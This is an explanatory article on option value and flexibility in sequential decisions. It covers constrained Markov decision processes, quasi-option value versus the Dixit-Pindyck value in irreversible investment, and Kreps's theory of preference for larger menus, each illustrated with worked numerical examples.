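# Option value and flexibility in sequential decisions and constrained Markov decision processes

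## Sequential decisions, constraints and the two meanings of a constraint boundary

Option value is the gain in expected value from being able to choose later instead of committing now. The economist Burton Weisbrod introduced the term in 1964 for what people would pay to keep a park or railway line they might never use. The same idea applies in investment, environmental policy, robotics and machine learning, wherever a decision changes which actions will be available later. An option in this sense is a course of action that remains available. The word has a different meaning in hierarchical reinforcement learning, where an option is a multi-step action chosen as a unit.

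Keeping actions available usually means giving something up. A developer who leaves a valley undammed goes without the electricity, and a robot that keeps well clear of a staircase takes a longer route. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the value of the open choice and the constraints on the agent. Both can be modeled using a Markov decision process.

### States, policies and the Bellman equation

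A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of repeated choice that goes back to the operations research of the 1950s. At each step, the agent (whatever makes the choices) is in some state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that still affects them. For a delivery robot in an office building, the state might be its position, speed, battery charge and the parcels on board.

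A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it arrives in one step and as 8.1 if it arrives in two. The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the expected discounted total of rewards for an agent that starts there and follows the policy. The optimal value function, V, gives the highest expected discounted total that any policy can achieve from each state.

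The Bellman equation ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The value of a state is therefore the expected immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, for the action that makes this total largest. If the problem has a last step, we solve the equation backwards from there.

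Suppose the robot leaves its depot with one parcel, which a colleague in office A or a colleague in office B can sign for. Exactly one of them is in, each with probability one half, and the robot can detect which only at a junction in the hall. Delivering to the occupied office earns 10, and going to the empty one earns nothing. The robot could instead take the lift to the mail room, earning 3 for dropping off a letter on the way and 5 for leaving the parcel there.

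At the junction, if A is in, the two doors are worth 10 and 0, so the better door is worth 10. The better door is also worth 10 if B is in. The hall route is therefore worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the lift is worth 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5. The best first action is the hall, even though it gives no immediate reward, and the depot has value 9.

If the robot must choose an office before it leaves, the hall route is worth only 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the lift is the better option at 7.5. Being free to choose at the junction adds 4.5 to the value of the hall route and 1.5 to the value of the depot. All of that gain comes from learning who is in before choosing, which economists distinguish as quasi-option value. The Bellman equation already includes this gain because it takes the maximum in each possible later state and then averages, while a committed plan averages first and then takes the maximum. An average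 of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages, and the difference is the value of being able to choose later.

An extra action can therefore never lower V, and an action that is never the best one, such as a third door to a broom cupboard, leaves V unchanged. V already includes the value of open choices, so a separate bonus for them counts that value twice. If the reward for the letter rises from 3 to 5, the lift is worth 9.5 and the hall route 9, so the lift is the better choice. A designer who adds 1 to the hall route because it ends at two doors raises its score to 10, and the robot then takes the hall route and loses half a point.

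People may still have reason to measure or reward flexibility separately, because calculating expected reward requires a known reward function, correct probabilities and enough computing power, and real problems often lack at least one of these. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states. A designer may not know which tasks the robot will have next year, and its wheels may slip in ways the model omits. A person may not know what she will want. Some people may also believe that having a choice is valuable regardless of what one chooses, and computing expected reward can't settle whether choice has such value.

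### Three kinds of limit

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has one or more costs as well as rewards, and the total of each cost must stay within a set limit. The standard book is Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Its publisher, Routledge, describes a single controller that has several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and minimises one cost subject to inequality limits on the others. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sets out seven ways to formulate constraints. Three kinds of constraint are enough for most of the arguments about flexibility, and the delivery robot can illustrate all three.

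Give the robot two possible daily rounds. The short round uses 6 units of charge and earns 6; the full round uses 14 and earns 12. The limit is 10 units. (Within a single day, discounting can be left aside.)

A limit on expected total cost is the usual CMDP constraint. In the notation of Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, the agent maximises expected discounted reward subject to

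J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ δ

where π is the policy, c the cost of each step and δ the budget. If the 10 units are the robot's share of the building's electricity, averaged over the year, this is the right form. The robot can toss a coin each morning between the two rounds. It then uses 10 units a day on average and earns 9.

If 10 units is instead the battery's capacity, the coin toss strands the robot in a corridor every other day on average. The limit must now hold on every path, with probability 1 and not only in expectation. Only the short round qualifies, and earnings drop by 3 points a day, to 6. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a form of this limit that must hold at every moment, with refuelling stops entered as negative costs. They motivate it with a vehicle's fuel tank, since "a car cannot run on expected or future gas". They prove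 that policies designed for expected-cost limits can break such a limit by an arbitrary amount. Wachi and colleagues observe that reward is usually lower under constraints that must hold with certainty, as it is for the robot.

In applied work, a policy can meet a limit on the average rate of violations by never violating the constraint in easy scenarios and often violating it in a hard one, a concern raised in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026). If one mission in ten is hard, an average limit of 5% still allows violations in half of the hard missions. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) raises the same objection for agents that must stay within budget on each request.

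The remaining kind of limit is a set of forbidden states. For the robot, these are the states in which it lies at the bottom of the stairs. Wachi and colleagues write this constraint as a cap on the expected discounted number of visits to unsafe states, which is an expected-cost limit with a cost of 1 per visit. A cap of zero bans those states outright. All three kinds of limit are equivalent at zero, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are zero on every path, but they differ when the budget is positive.

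If a rule is known in advance, a designer can also enforce it by deleting the actions that break it. The air-mission planner does this for one flight corridor. Whether another aircraft strays into closed airspace depends on how the mission unfolds, so the planner has to learn that part from costs.

### Two boundaries

"Boundary" has two meanings in this literature, and a good deal of apparent disagreement comes from running them together.

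The budget boundary is the set of policies whose expected cost exactly equals the budget. The coin-tossing robot's policy belongs to it. A policy that chose the full round only one day in four would use 8 units on average, leaving 2 units of slack. The robot uses less than its allowance on short days and more on full days, and only the average over the whole policy comes to 10, so the boundary doesn't correspond to any location in the building or any charge level. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when the constraint is active, meaning roughly that the limit is what holds the reward down, every optimal policy has expected cost exactly equal to the budget. One would expect this from the robot example, because a policy with slack can earn more reward by choosing the full round slightly more often.

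The state boundary consists of the states from which some available action leads to unavoidable failure. It does not coincide with the edge of the forbidden set. Suppose the robot rolls towards the stairs down a narrow corridor at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop. At 1 metre from the top step, it is still on the floor and no rule forbids its state, but it will fall whatever it does. At exactly 2 metres, only full braking can prevent the fall, so that state is on the boundary. The states from which the robot can avoid the fall for ever form the viability kernel.

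Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the same example with cars. A car following another too fast has not yet collided and may not at the next step, but braking can no longer prevent a later collision. They also distinguish the safety of a state from the safety of a policy. A state belongs to the largest safe region if some policy starting there would never violate the constraints, but the policy in use may still violate them. In their emergency-braking task, a policy trained for 50 steps drove out of a region it could have stayed in. After 10,000 steps, this problem had largely disappeared.

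The limiting case of a zero budget shows how the two boundaries differ. If a fall has a cost of 1, every policy that prevents falls has an expected cost of zero and is therefore on the budget boundary, whether it keeps the robot ten metres or ten centimetres from the stairs. Conversely, a robot can stay at the edge of the top step all day and use only half its electricity allowance.

The two notions coincide when a budget has to hold on every path, because the remaining budget can then become part of the state. Brahmanage and Kumar pair each state with a remaining budget δ and update it after each step to (δ − c)/γ, where c is the cost of the step and γ is the discount factor. A pair is safe if the least possible future cost from that state is no more than δ. A robot that has 3 units of charge left and needs 4 to reach its dock is then past a state boundary, just like one that can no longer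 brake. When transitions are random and the limit is on expected cost, this exact update does not work, and Brahmanage and Kumar have to track a different quantity.

### Five positions on keeping options open

Economists who study irreversible decisions treat option value as the value of learning. If better information will arrive before the next decision, leaving the valley undammed is worth more than it appears in a comparison that treats both choices as final. On this view, a correct solution to the problem already includes option value, as it did at the robot's junction, and the mistake is to plan as though one had to commit today.

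Another tradition starts from menus, which are sets of alternatives from which someone will choose later. A person unsure of her future tastes may prefer a larger menu even if she cannot name the item she wants it for. The desire for flexibility is then a feature of her preferences over menus.

Researchers in robotics and machine learning have also tried to measure an agent's future options without assuming a particular reward, by counting or weighting the states it can still reach. One such measure is empowerment, the most information that an agent's actions can carry about its later state.

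Much of the CMDP literature treats a constraint as a budget to use up, so any slack means forgone reward. The theorem about active constraints supports this view.

On the opposing view, constraints are edges to stay away from. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) trained agents to maximize both reward and the randomness of their actions. In a grid with a cliff, these agents gave up reward to keep their distance from the cliff. When randomness had more weight, they stayed farther away and took longer routes.

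A robot can use its whole electricity budget and still stay two metres from the stairs, so using a budget fully is compatible with keeping away from a physical edge. The two conflict when the budget is itself an allowance of failures, or when the cost estimate is too low and a policy aimed exactly at the limit exceeds it. The margin at the stairs is also needed only because of possible error. If the robot had a perfect model and its wheels never slipped, the shortest path, along the top step, would also be the best.

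The other disagreements are harder to resolve. If the Bellman equation already accounts for the value of later choices, a separate measure of flexibility is useful only if it captures something the equation leaves out. The candidates (unknown rewards, a faulty model, the value of choice itself) call for different measures. Two agents can have the same number of actions and very different prospects, so it matters whether flexibility is measured by actions, reachable states or attainable value. It is unclear whether more uncertainty always favours the flexible choice. It is also disputed whether agents need any added incentive to stay flexible, since an agent that only maximises reward may keep its options open anyway under most reward functions.

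## Option value as the value of learning before an irreversible choice

A government can dam a valley this year, or wait and decide next year. Once the valley is flooded, it cannot be restored. Waiting means losing a year of electricity, but by next year biologists may know whether the valley holds a species worth more than the power. Two groups of economists, working mostly separately, asked how much it is worth to be able to decide next year.

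The early work came from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify restricting a development. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, pointed out that firms can rarely recover what they invest but can usually delay investing. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, developed the analogy between such projects and financial options.

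### The older option value

Weisbrod's option value of 1964 is a different quantity. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance she will want to visit a park next summer, and a visit would then be worth 100 to her. Her expected benefit is 50, but she might pay 55 today for guaranteed access. In the terms of *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, 55 is her option price and the extra 5 is her option value. She doesn't expect to learn anything before she pays. The extra 5 is like an insurance premium, and Graham-Tomasi (1993) reports in *Quasi-Option Value* that later research traced it to risk aversion.

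This kind of option value can also be negative. The woman pays for the guarantee whether or not she visits the park, so if she tends to stay at home in the summers when she is short of money, she might offer only 45. In *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, Mäler and Fisher derive a formula in which the value of an environmental improvement depends on the covariance between the benefit and the person's need for money. Arrow and Fisher called their own concept quasi-option value to distinguish it from this one. Quasi-option value requires at least two decisions with some learning in between, exists even for people who are indifferent to risk, and is never negative.

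### Three planners and one valley

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, combines the environmental and business versions in one model with two periods. In each period the planner leaves the valley alone (x = 0) or develops it (x = 1), and development in period 1 forces x₂ = 1. Total welfare is u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₁, x₂, θ), where θ is the uncertain quantity, such as the value of the valley's species. The planner doesn't know θ in period 1 but learns it before period 2.

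Traeger compares three decision makers, who put different values on leaving the valley alone in period 1:

Vₙ(0) = u₁(0) + E[ u₂(0, 0, θ) ]

Vₚ(0) = u₁(0) + max over x₂ of E[ u₂(0, x₂, θ) ]

Vₗ(0) = u₁(0) + E[ max over x₂ of u₂(0, x₂, θ) ]

The now-or-never planner (n) assumes that a valley left undeveloped today will stay undeveloped. The postponing planner (p) knows that development is still possible in period 2 but expects to learn nothing before then. The learning planner (l) expects to see θ before making the period 2 choice. All three assign the same value to developing at once, V(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)], because it leaves no choice to make in period 2.

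Suppose developing now yields 10 immediately and then, with equal chance, either +60 or −40. Developing later yields only the second payoff, and never developing yields 0. Without discounting, the second payoff averages 10, so developing now is worth 20 to every planner. If the valley is left undeveloped in period 1, the postponing planner will develop it in period 2 for an expected 10. The learning planner will develop it only after learning that the payoff will be +60, for an expected 0.5 × 60 = 30.

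| Planner | Develop now | Leave the valley for now |
|---|---|---|
| Now or never | 20 | 0 |
| Can postpone | 20 | 10 |
| Can postpone and learn | 20 | 30 |

Only the learning planner waits. The economists' quantities are all differences between entries in this table. The net present value of ordinary cost-benefit analysis, NPV, is V(1) − Vₙ(0) = 20. The others are:

- Simple option value: SOV = Vₚ(0) − Vₙ(0) = 10. This is the value of being able to develop later without learning anything.
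- Quasi-option value: QOV = Vₗ(0) − Vₚ(0) = 20. This is the value of learning, given that the planner waits.
- Dixit-Pindyck option value: DPOV = max{V(1), Vₗ(0)} − max{V(1), Vₙ(0)} = 30 − 20 = 10. This is how much the whole opportunity gains when "now or never" becomes "now or later, with learning".

The QOV is 20 because information lets the planner cancel the project after bad news, which avoids a loss of 40 half the time. Without that information, a planner who postponed would develop in period 2 whatever the value of θ.

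Traeger proves a decision rule for each approach. With quasi-option value, the planner should develop now if NPV > QOV + SOV and wait if NPV < QOV + SOV. In the example, NPV is 20 and QOV + SOV is 30, so waiting is worth 10 more than developing now. With the Dixit-Pindyck value, the planner should wait whenever DPOV is positive. If DPOV is zero, the planner should follow the ordinary rule and develop now if NPV is positive, and otherwise never develop. In the example, DPOV is 10, which equals the gain from waiting.

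If the immediate gain rises from 10 to 25, developing now is worth 35 and waiting is still worth 30, so the planner should act at once. Quasi-option value is still 20, because it measures what information would be worth if the planner waited, but the Dixit-Pindyck value drops to zero. A positive quasi-option value therefore justifies delay only if it exceeds the cost of delay.

Leaving out the simple option value causes the opposite mistake. With an immediate gain of 15, NPV is 25 and QOV is 20, so a planner who compared only those two numbers would develop, even though waiting is worth 30.

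Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives an easier rule to remember, which is to invest only when the cost of deferring the project exceeds the value of the information gained by waiting. In the valley, waiting gives up the immediate gain but provides information worth 20. The planner should therefore wait if the immediate gain is below 20 and develop if it is above 20.

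Delay often reduces a project's value even when no immediate gain is lost, because later rewards count for less. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and then pays 4 or 0 with equal chance, so its NPV is 1. Postponing the project multiplies its cost and payoffs by the discount factor γ. The simple option value is γ and the quasi-option value is γ/2, so waiting is better only if their sum, 1.5γ, exceeds the NPV of 1, which requires γ to be above 2/3.

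Dixit and Pindyck's best-known example combines these effects. A factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now, and next year the price will change permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal chance. At 10% interest, building now is worth $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is the difference, $173. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) adds the case of a firm that commits today to building next year whatever the price, which is worth $545. Delay alone therefore costs the firm $55, and learning the price before deciding gains it $227.

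### What the information has to do

Information has value only if it could change the decision. Suppose the valley's second payoff is either +60 or +5. The planner would develop in both cases, so learning which one holds is worth nothing, even though the outcome is uncertain.

Real information is also rarely perfect. Graham-Tomasi handles this by including the planner's beliefs in the state, which then consists of the condition of the resource and the probability the planner gives to each θ. The planner updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each signal, and the Bellman equation applies to the combined state. A more informative source of signals can never lower the value of the problem.

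Suppose that waiting gives the valley's planner a biological survey that is right 80% of the time instead of certain knowledge. After a favourable report, the expected second payoff is 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 40 = 40. After an unfavourable one it is −20, and the planner leaves the valley alone. Each report is equally likely, so waiting is worth 20, the same as developing now. A more accurate survey makes waiting the better choice. If the survey is right less than 60% of the time, the expected second payoff is positive even after an unfavourable report, so the planner would develop after either report and quasi-option value is zero.

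The choice also has to be hard to reverse. The OECD chapter notes that irreversibility is a matter of degree, since a secondary forest can grow back where farmers cleared a primary one. If the planner could restore the valley for 15 after bad news, developing now would be worth 10 + 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 15 = 32.5, more than the 30 from waiting. Developing now is better than waiting whenever restoration costs less than 20.

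### How large it is

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, calculated option value for a real plant under partly invented conditions. A search in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, had found a perennial wild relative of corn that breeders might use to produce a cheaper crop. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving the plant's habitat would bring any benefit, up to $6.82 billion, and a 90% chance that developing it would, up to $7 billion. The expected future benefit was $3.111 billion from development and $0.763 billion from preservation.

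The option value came to $0.328 billion, so the planner should develop only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. The much larger gap in expected future benefits does not enter the comparison, because a tract left alone today can still be developed in period 2. These figures depend on the assumed distributions and are more useful as an illustration of the method than as an estimate of the habitat's value.

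Field evidence is thin. According to the OECD chapter, Bulte and colleagues estimated in 2002 that uncertainty about the value of Costa Rica's forests justified conserving more of them, but that this effect mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a 2008 survey about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, Corrigan and colleagues estimated the cost of giving up a year's learning at more than 75% of people's average willingness to pay for improvements. The survey had 158 respondents and used hypothetical payments. The two results differ widely, and neither provides a figure that a planner could apply to another site.

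### Do the two traditions measure the same thing?

Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, a working paper later published in 2000, that quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck value are equivalent. If so, environmental economists could use the much larger body of results about investment and financial options.

Fisher's argument went as follows. For Dixit and Pindyck, the alternative to investing now is never investing, with a value of zero. In the environmental setting, Fisher replaced that zero with the value of leaving the land alone and perhaps developing it later without new information, which is Vₚ(0). The option value then becomes

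max{V(1), Vₗ(0)} − max{V(1), Vₚ(0)}

Fisher cancelled the terms the two maxima have in common and was left with Vₗ(0) − Vₚ(0), which is quasi-option value. The cancellation is valid only if leaving the land alone is the better choice in both maxima. In the valley, the expression is max{20, 30} − max{20, 10} = 10, but Fisher's shortcut gives 30 − 10 = 20.

Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, pointed out flaws in the proof and split the Dixit-Pindyck option value (DPOV) into quasi-option value and pure postponement value. The pure postponement value is the value of delay without learning, Vₚ(0) − V(1). In the valley, it is 10 − 20 = −10. Adding it to the quasi-option value of 20 gives the correct DPOV of 10.

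In *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, a response to an earlier version of that paper, Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004) found both sides incomplete, since each result holds under its own assumption about what a planner who expects to learn nothing would do in period 1. Fisher had in effect assumed that this planner would leave the land alone, while Mensink and Requate had assumed that the planner would develop it.

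Traeger's general formula covers all the cases:

DPOV = QOV + SOV − max{NPV, 0} − min{Vₗ(0) − V(1), 0}

The last term only keeps the DPOV from falling below zero when acting now is best. Changing the immediate gain in the valley shows how far apart the two values can be:

| Immediate gain | NPV | SOV | QOV | DPOV | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 35 | 10 | 20 | 0 | Develop now |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 | Wait |
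| −15 | −5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | Wait |

The bottom row also counts against Fisher's attempt to reconcile the two interpretations. He held that the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker expects to learn. With an immediate loss of 15, developing now is worth −5, while developing in period 2 is worth 10 even without new information, because postponing avoids the loss.

The two values are equal when the NPV is zero or negative and a delayed project would be worth nothing without learning. For example, if the second payoff is +40 or −60 and the immediate gain is 10, both values are 20. The finance-framework paper reports that Fisher conceded in 2005 that they are equal only in special cases. The two are still confused, however. The OECD chapter cites Traeger's proof that they are distinct but then describes them as the same in its conclusion.

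Comparing quasi-option value with the value of information can mislead in a similar way. Fisher and Hanemann define the value of information as the gain from learning when the planner makes the best first choice both with and without it. It is 10 in the original valley and zero when the immediate gain is 25, since the planner then develops anyway. Quasi-option value is 20 in both cases, and they prove that it is never less than the value of information. The finance-framework paper calls this bound an error because the DPOV can exceed the QOV, as it does in the bottom row of the table. That objection is valid only if the planner without information also cannot postpone. If that planner can postpone, they get 10 in the bottom row, so information adds 20 and the bound holds.

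The Dixit-Pindyck value is the simpler decision rule, since its sign alone shows whether to wait. Quasi-option value and simple option value are more useful for explaining the decision, because they separate the planner's gain from learning from the value of delay without learning.

### Why a correct planner needs no bonus

The learning planner uses none of these quantities. It solves the two-period Bellman equation, finds that waiting is worth 30 and developing 20, and waits. Freeman and colleagues, whom the OECD chapter quotes, conclude that someone who can plan this way "has no reason to calculate quasi-option value". Calculating it requires Vₗ(0), and anyone who has Vₗ(0) can compare it with V(1) directly.

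A flexibility bonus therefore corrects for something the plan leaves out, and its proper size depends on what that is. To value waiting correctly in the valley, the now-or-never planner must add 30, the postponing planner 20 and the learning planner nothing. Any bonus the learning planner added would count the same value twice, as the bonus did for the delivery robot.

A rough correction may be good enough for planners who leave out part of the value of waiting. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have replaced uncertain benefits with their expected values. If a now-or-never planner added any fixed sum between 20 and 35 to the value of waiting, the choice would be right whether the immediate gain was 10 or 25. But the planner could know that this range was safe only after solving both problems properly.

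The conclusion also depends on a correct model, and a model with correct payoffs can still be wrong about learning. An agent whose state leaves out its beliefs, or whose model has no signal arriving between the two choices, will plan like the postponing planner even if it solves its equations exactly. The model must also correctly describe where information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann assume that research reveals the valley's worth whether or not anyone builds there. If building is itself the way to learn, or if the planner can choose how much to build, as in the cases Larry Epstein analysed, the prospect of information need not favour waiting. Finally, the planner must be able to assign payoffs to the later choices, which is difficult if she doesn't yet know what she will want. David Kreps's theorem about menus addresses this case.

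## Preference for larger menus under uncertain future tastes

Suppose a woman has to book a restaurant today for a dinner three months away. She doesn't know what she will feel like eating, and she couldn't list her possible moods or give their probabilities, as Traeger's planner could for the possible values of a valley. But she can still say which restaurant she would rather book. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) worked out what can be inferred from her choices between menus alone.

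*Preference for Commitment* (Dean, 2022) describes the usual approach, which values a menu by its best item because it assumes the diner will pick that item. Under this rule, merging two menus can never produce a menu better than both, because the best item on the merged menu was already on one of them. A diner who prefers a restaurant with steak and salad to one with only steak, and to one with only salad, breaks the rule. Kreps explains this preference by the diner's uncertainty about her future tastes.

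### Kreps's theorem

Write x ⪰ y if she likes menu x at least as much as menu y, x ≻ y if she likes it strictly more, and x ~ y if she is indifferent. There are finitely many dishes. Kreps's axioms are:

- Order: she can compare any two menus, and her comparisons are transitive.
- Monotonicity: if x ⊇ y, then x ⪰ y. Extra dishes never make a menu worse.
- Worthless additions stay worthless: if x ~ x ∪ y, then x ∪ z ~ x ∪ y ∪ z for every menu z.

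The last axiom is the most important. It requires that if adding an omelette to a menu of steak is worth nothing to her, adding one to a menu of steak and salad is also worth nothing. Someone who feels that a menu offers a real choice only once it has three dishes would violate this axiom, because she would value adding the omelette to steak and salad but not to steak alone.

Kreps proved that a ranking of menus satisfies these axioms exactly when there is a list S of possible tastes, and a utility U(b, s) of each dish b under each taste s, such that the ranking agrees with

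V(x) = Σ over s in S of [ max over b in x of U(b, s) ]

She behaves as if she will learn her taste s before ordering, choose the best dish for it, and value the menu by adding up these best utilities. Here is an example with two tastes:

| Dish | Utility if hungry | Utility if not hungry |
|---|---|---|
| Steak | 10 | 1 |
| Salad | 3 | 8 |
| Omelette | 6 | 6 |

The menu {steak, omelette} is worth 10 + 6 = 16, and {salad, omelette} is worth 6 + 8 = 14. Their union is worth 10 + 8 = 18, more than either. If she had to order today, she would choose the omelette, which is worth 12, compared with 11 for steak or salad. But the omelette adds no value to a menu that already has both steak and salad, because it is never the best dish on the night.

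A sum of this kind must satisfy the last axiom. Adding dishes can't lower any of the maxima, so if the sum stays the same, every maximum does too. For each taste, then, the original menu already had something at least as good as the new dishes. A longer menu that includes the original dishes has it too, so adding the new dishes there doesn't change the sum either.

The converse is more surprising because the axioms don't mention tastes. One way to construct them is to define a pass-or-fail taste for each menu m. A dish satisfies this taste if adding it to m would improve m, and a menu satisfies it if at least one of its dishes does. Suppose menu x satisfies every taste that menu y satisfies. No dish in x can improve x, so x fails the taste built from x, and y must fail it too. Adding any single dish from y therefore doesn't improve x, and by repeated use of the last axiom, neither does adding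 all of them. So x ~ x ∪ y, and x ⪰ y by monotonicity. A similar argument shows that a menu satisfying strictly more of these tastes is strictly better.

Kreps's formula takes the maximum under each taste and then adds the results, just as the learning planner took the maximum for each θ and then averaged. The difference between choosing on the night (18) and ordering today (12) corresponds to quasi-option value. But the planner started with a list of possible values of θ, whereas Kreps derives the list of tastes from her choices.

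### Can her choices identify her tastes?

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, point out that many different lists of tastes can fit the same choices. Take someone who ranks menus of three dishes purely by how long they are. Either of these lists explains her choices:

| Dish | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
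| Steak | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Salad | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Omelette | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6 with the A tastes, and 3, 5 and 6 with the B tastes. Both lists of tastes rank the menus the same way, but they have no taste in common. Under every A taste she has one favourite and is indifferent between the other two dishes, while under the B tastes she is never indifferent.

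Dekel and colleagues resolve this by letting menus contain lotteries. Suppose a restaurant serves steak and a surprise dish that is equally likely to be salad or omelette. It then adds a second surprise dish that is equally likely to be steak or salad. If she has the A tastes, the menu's value stays at 5. If she has the B tastes, its value rises from 4.5 to 5, because under taste B2 the new dish is worth 1.5 and the others are worth only 1 each. Whether she would pay for the addition therefore shows which list describes her tastes.

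Dekel and colleagues' general result needs only three assumptions about a person's preferences: her ranking of menus is a continuous ordering, she is not indifferent between all menus, and she does not care whether she may also toss a coin between the items on a menu. They prove that her choices between menus then fit a list of tastes, each represented by an expected utility function over lotteries. If a finite list of this kind fits, it is the only one that does.

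The proof uses the fact that expected utility makes indifference curves straight. One can therefore draw a menu of lotteries as a shape with a flat edge for each candidate taste. Pushing out a single edge improves the best available lottery only for the taste that matches that edge. If that taste is among the agent's possible future tastes, some extension of this kind must change how much she likes the menu.

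Choices over time can replace the lotteries. *Learning the Krepsian State* (Piermont, Takeoka and Teper, 2016) considers menus of meal sequences and assumes that the decision maker's ranking of dishes stays the same from day to day. Each day of a sequence picks one dish over another, such as steak over salad, so a sequence can be uniquely best for one particular ranking. She values adding that sequence to a menu only if she thinks she might have that ranking.

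But neither Kreps's model nor that of Dekel and colleagues separates tastes from beliefs, as Sadowski (2013) notes in *Contingent preference for flexibility*. Suppose the woman in the first example thinks she is equally likely to be hungry or not. A second woman is 80% sure she will be hungry. Her utilities are the same as the first woman's when she is hungry and four times as large when she isn't. The two make identical choices between menus, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. A strong preference for flexibility may therefore come from a likely change of taste or from an unlikely change that matters a great deal.

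Separating the two takes more data. Dekel and colleagues suggest including the price of the meal, and assume that her feelings about money don't vary with her appetite. Sadowski lets her choice between menus depend on observable events.

It is also unclear how literally to take the list of tastes. Dekel and colleagues wanted a model of unforeseen contingencies, meaning situations the person can't describe in advance. Yet their theorem represents her as having a complete view of how well each dish might suit her. They leave open whether she foresees these possibilities or only chooses as if she did.

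### Uncertain menus and repeated choices

*Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework* (Nehring, 1999) studies choices between acts, which assign a menu to each state of the world, so the menu itself depends on chance. For example, one restaurant serves steak and salad on dry days and steak and omelette on wet days. A second serves all three dishes on dry days and only steak on wet days. If half the days are wet, each dish is available equally often at both restaurants, but only the first always has something besides steak. With the utilities in the first example, the first restaurant is worth (18 + 16) / 2 = 17 and the second (18 + 11) / 2 = 14.5.

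Nehring's main axiom favours the act that gives more opportunities in expectation, and he proves that this axiom characterises people who maximise the expected value of the best available item. The probabilities of wet and dry days also make the size of the differences in value between menus meaningful. In Kreps's setting only the ranking of menus has meaning, so we can't say whether the second dish adds more than the third. Dekel and colleagues report that Nehring obtains a unique list of tastes by restricting each taste to two levels of utility, like the pass-or-fail tastes above, though his list is usually longer than necessary.

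The woman in Kreps's example chooses a menu once and then a dish once, but many decisions recur. Someone who spends less this month has a larger menu next month, and then has to decide again how much to spend. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* (Krishna and Sadowski, 2010) extends Kreps's approach to such problems and represents preferences with Bellman equations. It shows that choices identify the discount factor and the beliefs about future tastes. In the published version (Sadowski and Krishna, 2014), tastes depend on an observable state of the world that follows a Markov process, and greater preference for flexibility corresponds to more widely spread beliefs about tastes.

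Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, write out an equation of this kind. If z is what she consumes now and A is the menu she will have next, then

U(z, A) = u(z) + γ · E[ max over p in A of U′(p) ]

Here u is her current taste, U′ is her utility in the next period, and the expectation is conditional on everything she knows now. Frick and colleagues derive the equation from a preference for flexibility, correct foresight about her own later choices, and some technical conditions.

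Suppose the steakhouse offers a gift worth 3 today to anyone who books now, and the woman thinks she is equally likely to be hungry or not. With γ = 0.9, booking the steakhouse is worth 3 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 7.95. The restaurant that serves steak and salad is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so she should turn down the gift. She should accept a gift worth more than 3.15.

This is an MDP whose state includes her taste, so a planner who knows how her tastes may change needs no extra reward for long menus. A planner who knows only her average utility for each dish would compare 5.5 for steak, 5.5 for salad and 6 for an omelette, and would see no reason to keep two dishes available. In that case, her preference for flexibility is evidence that the planner's reward function is incomplete.

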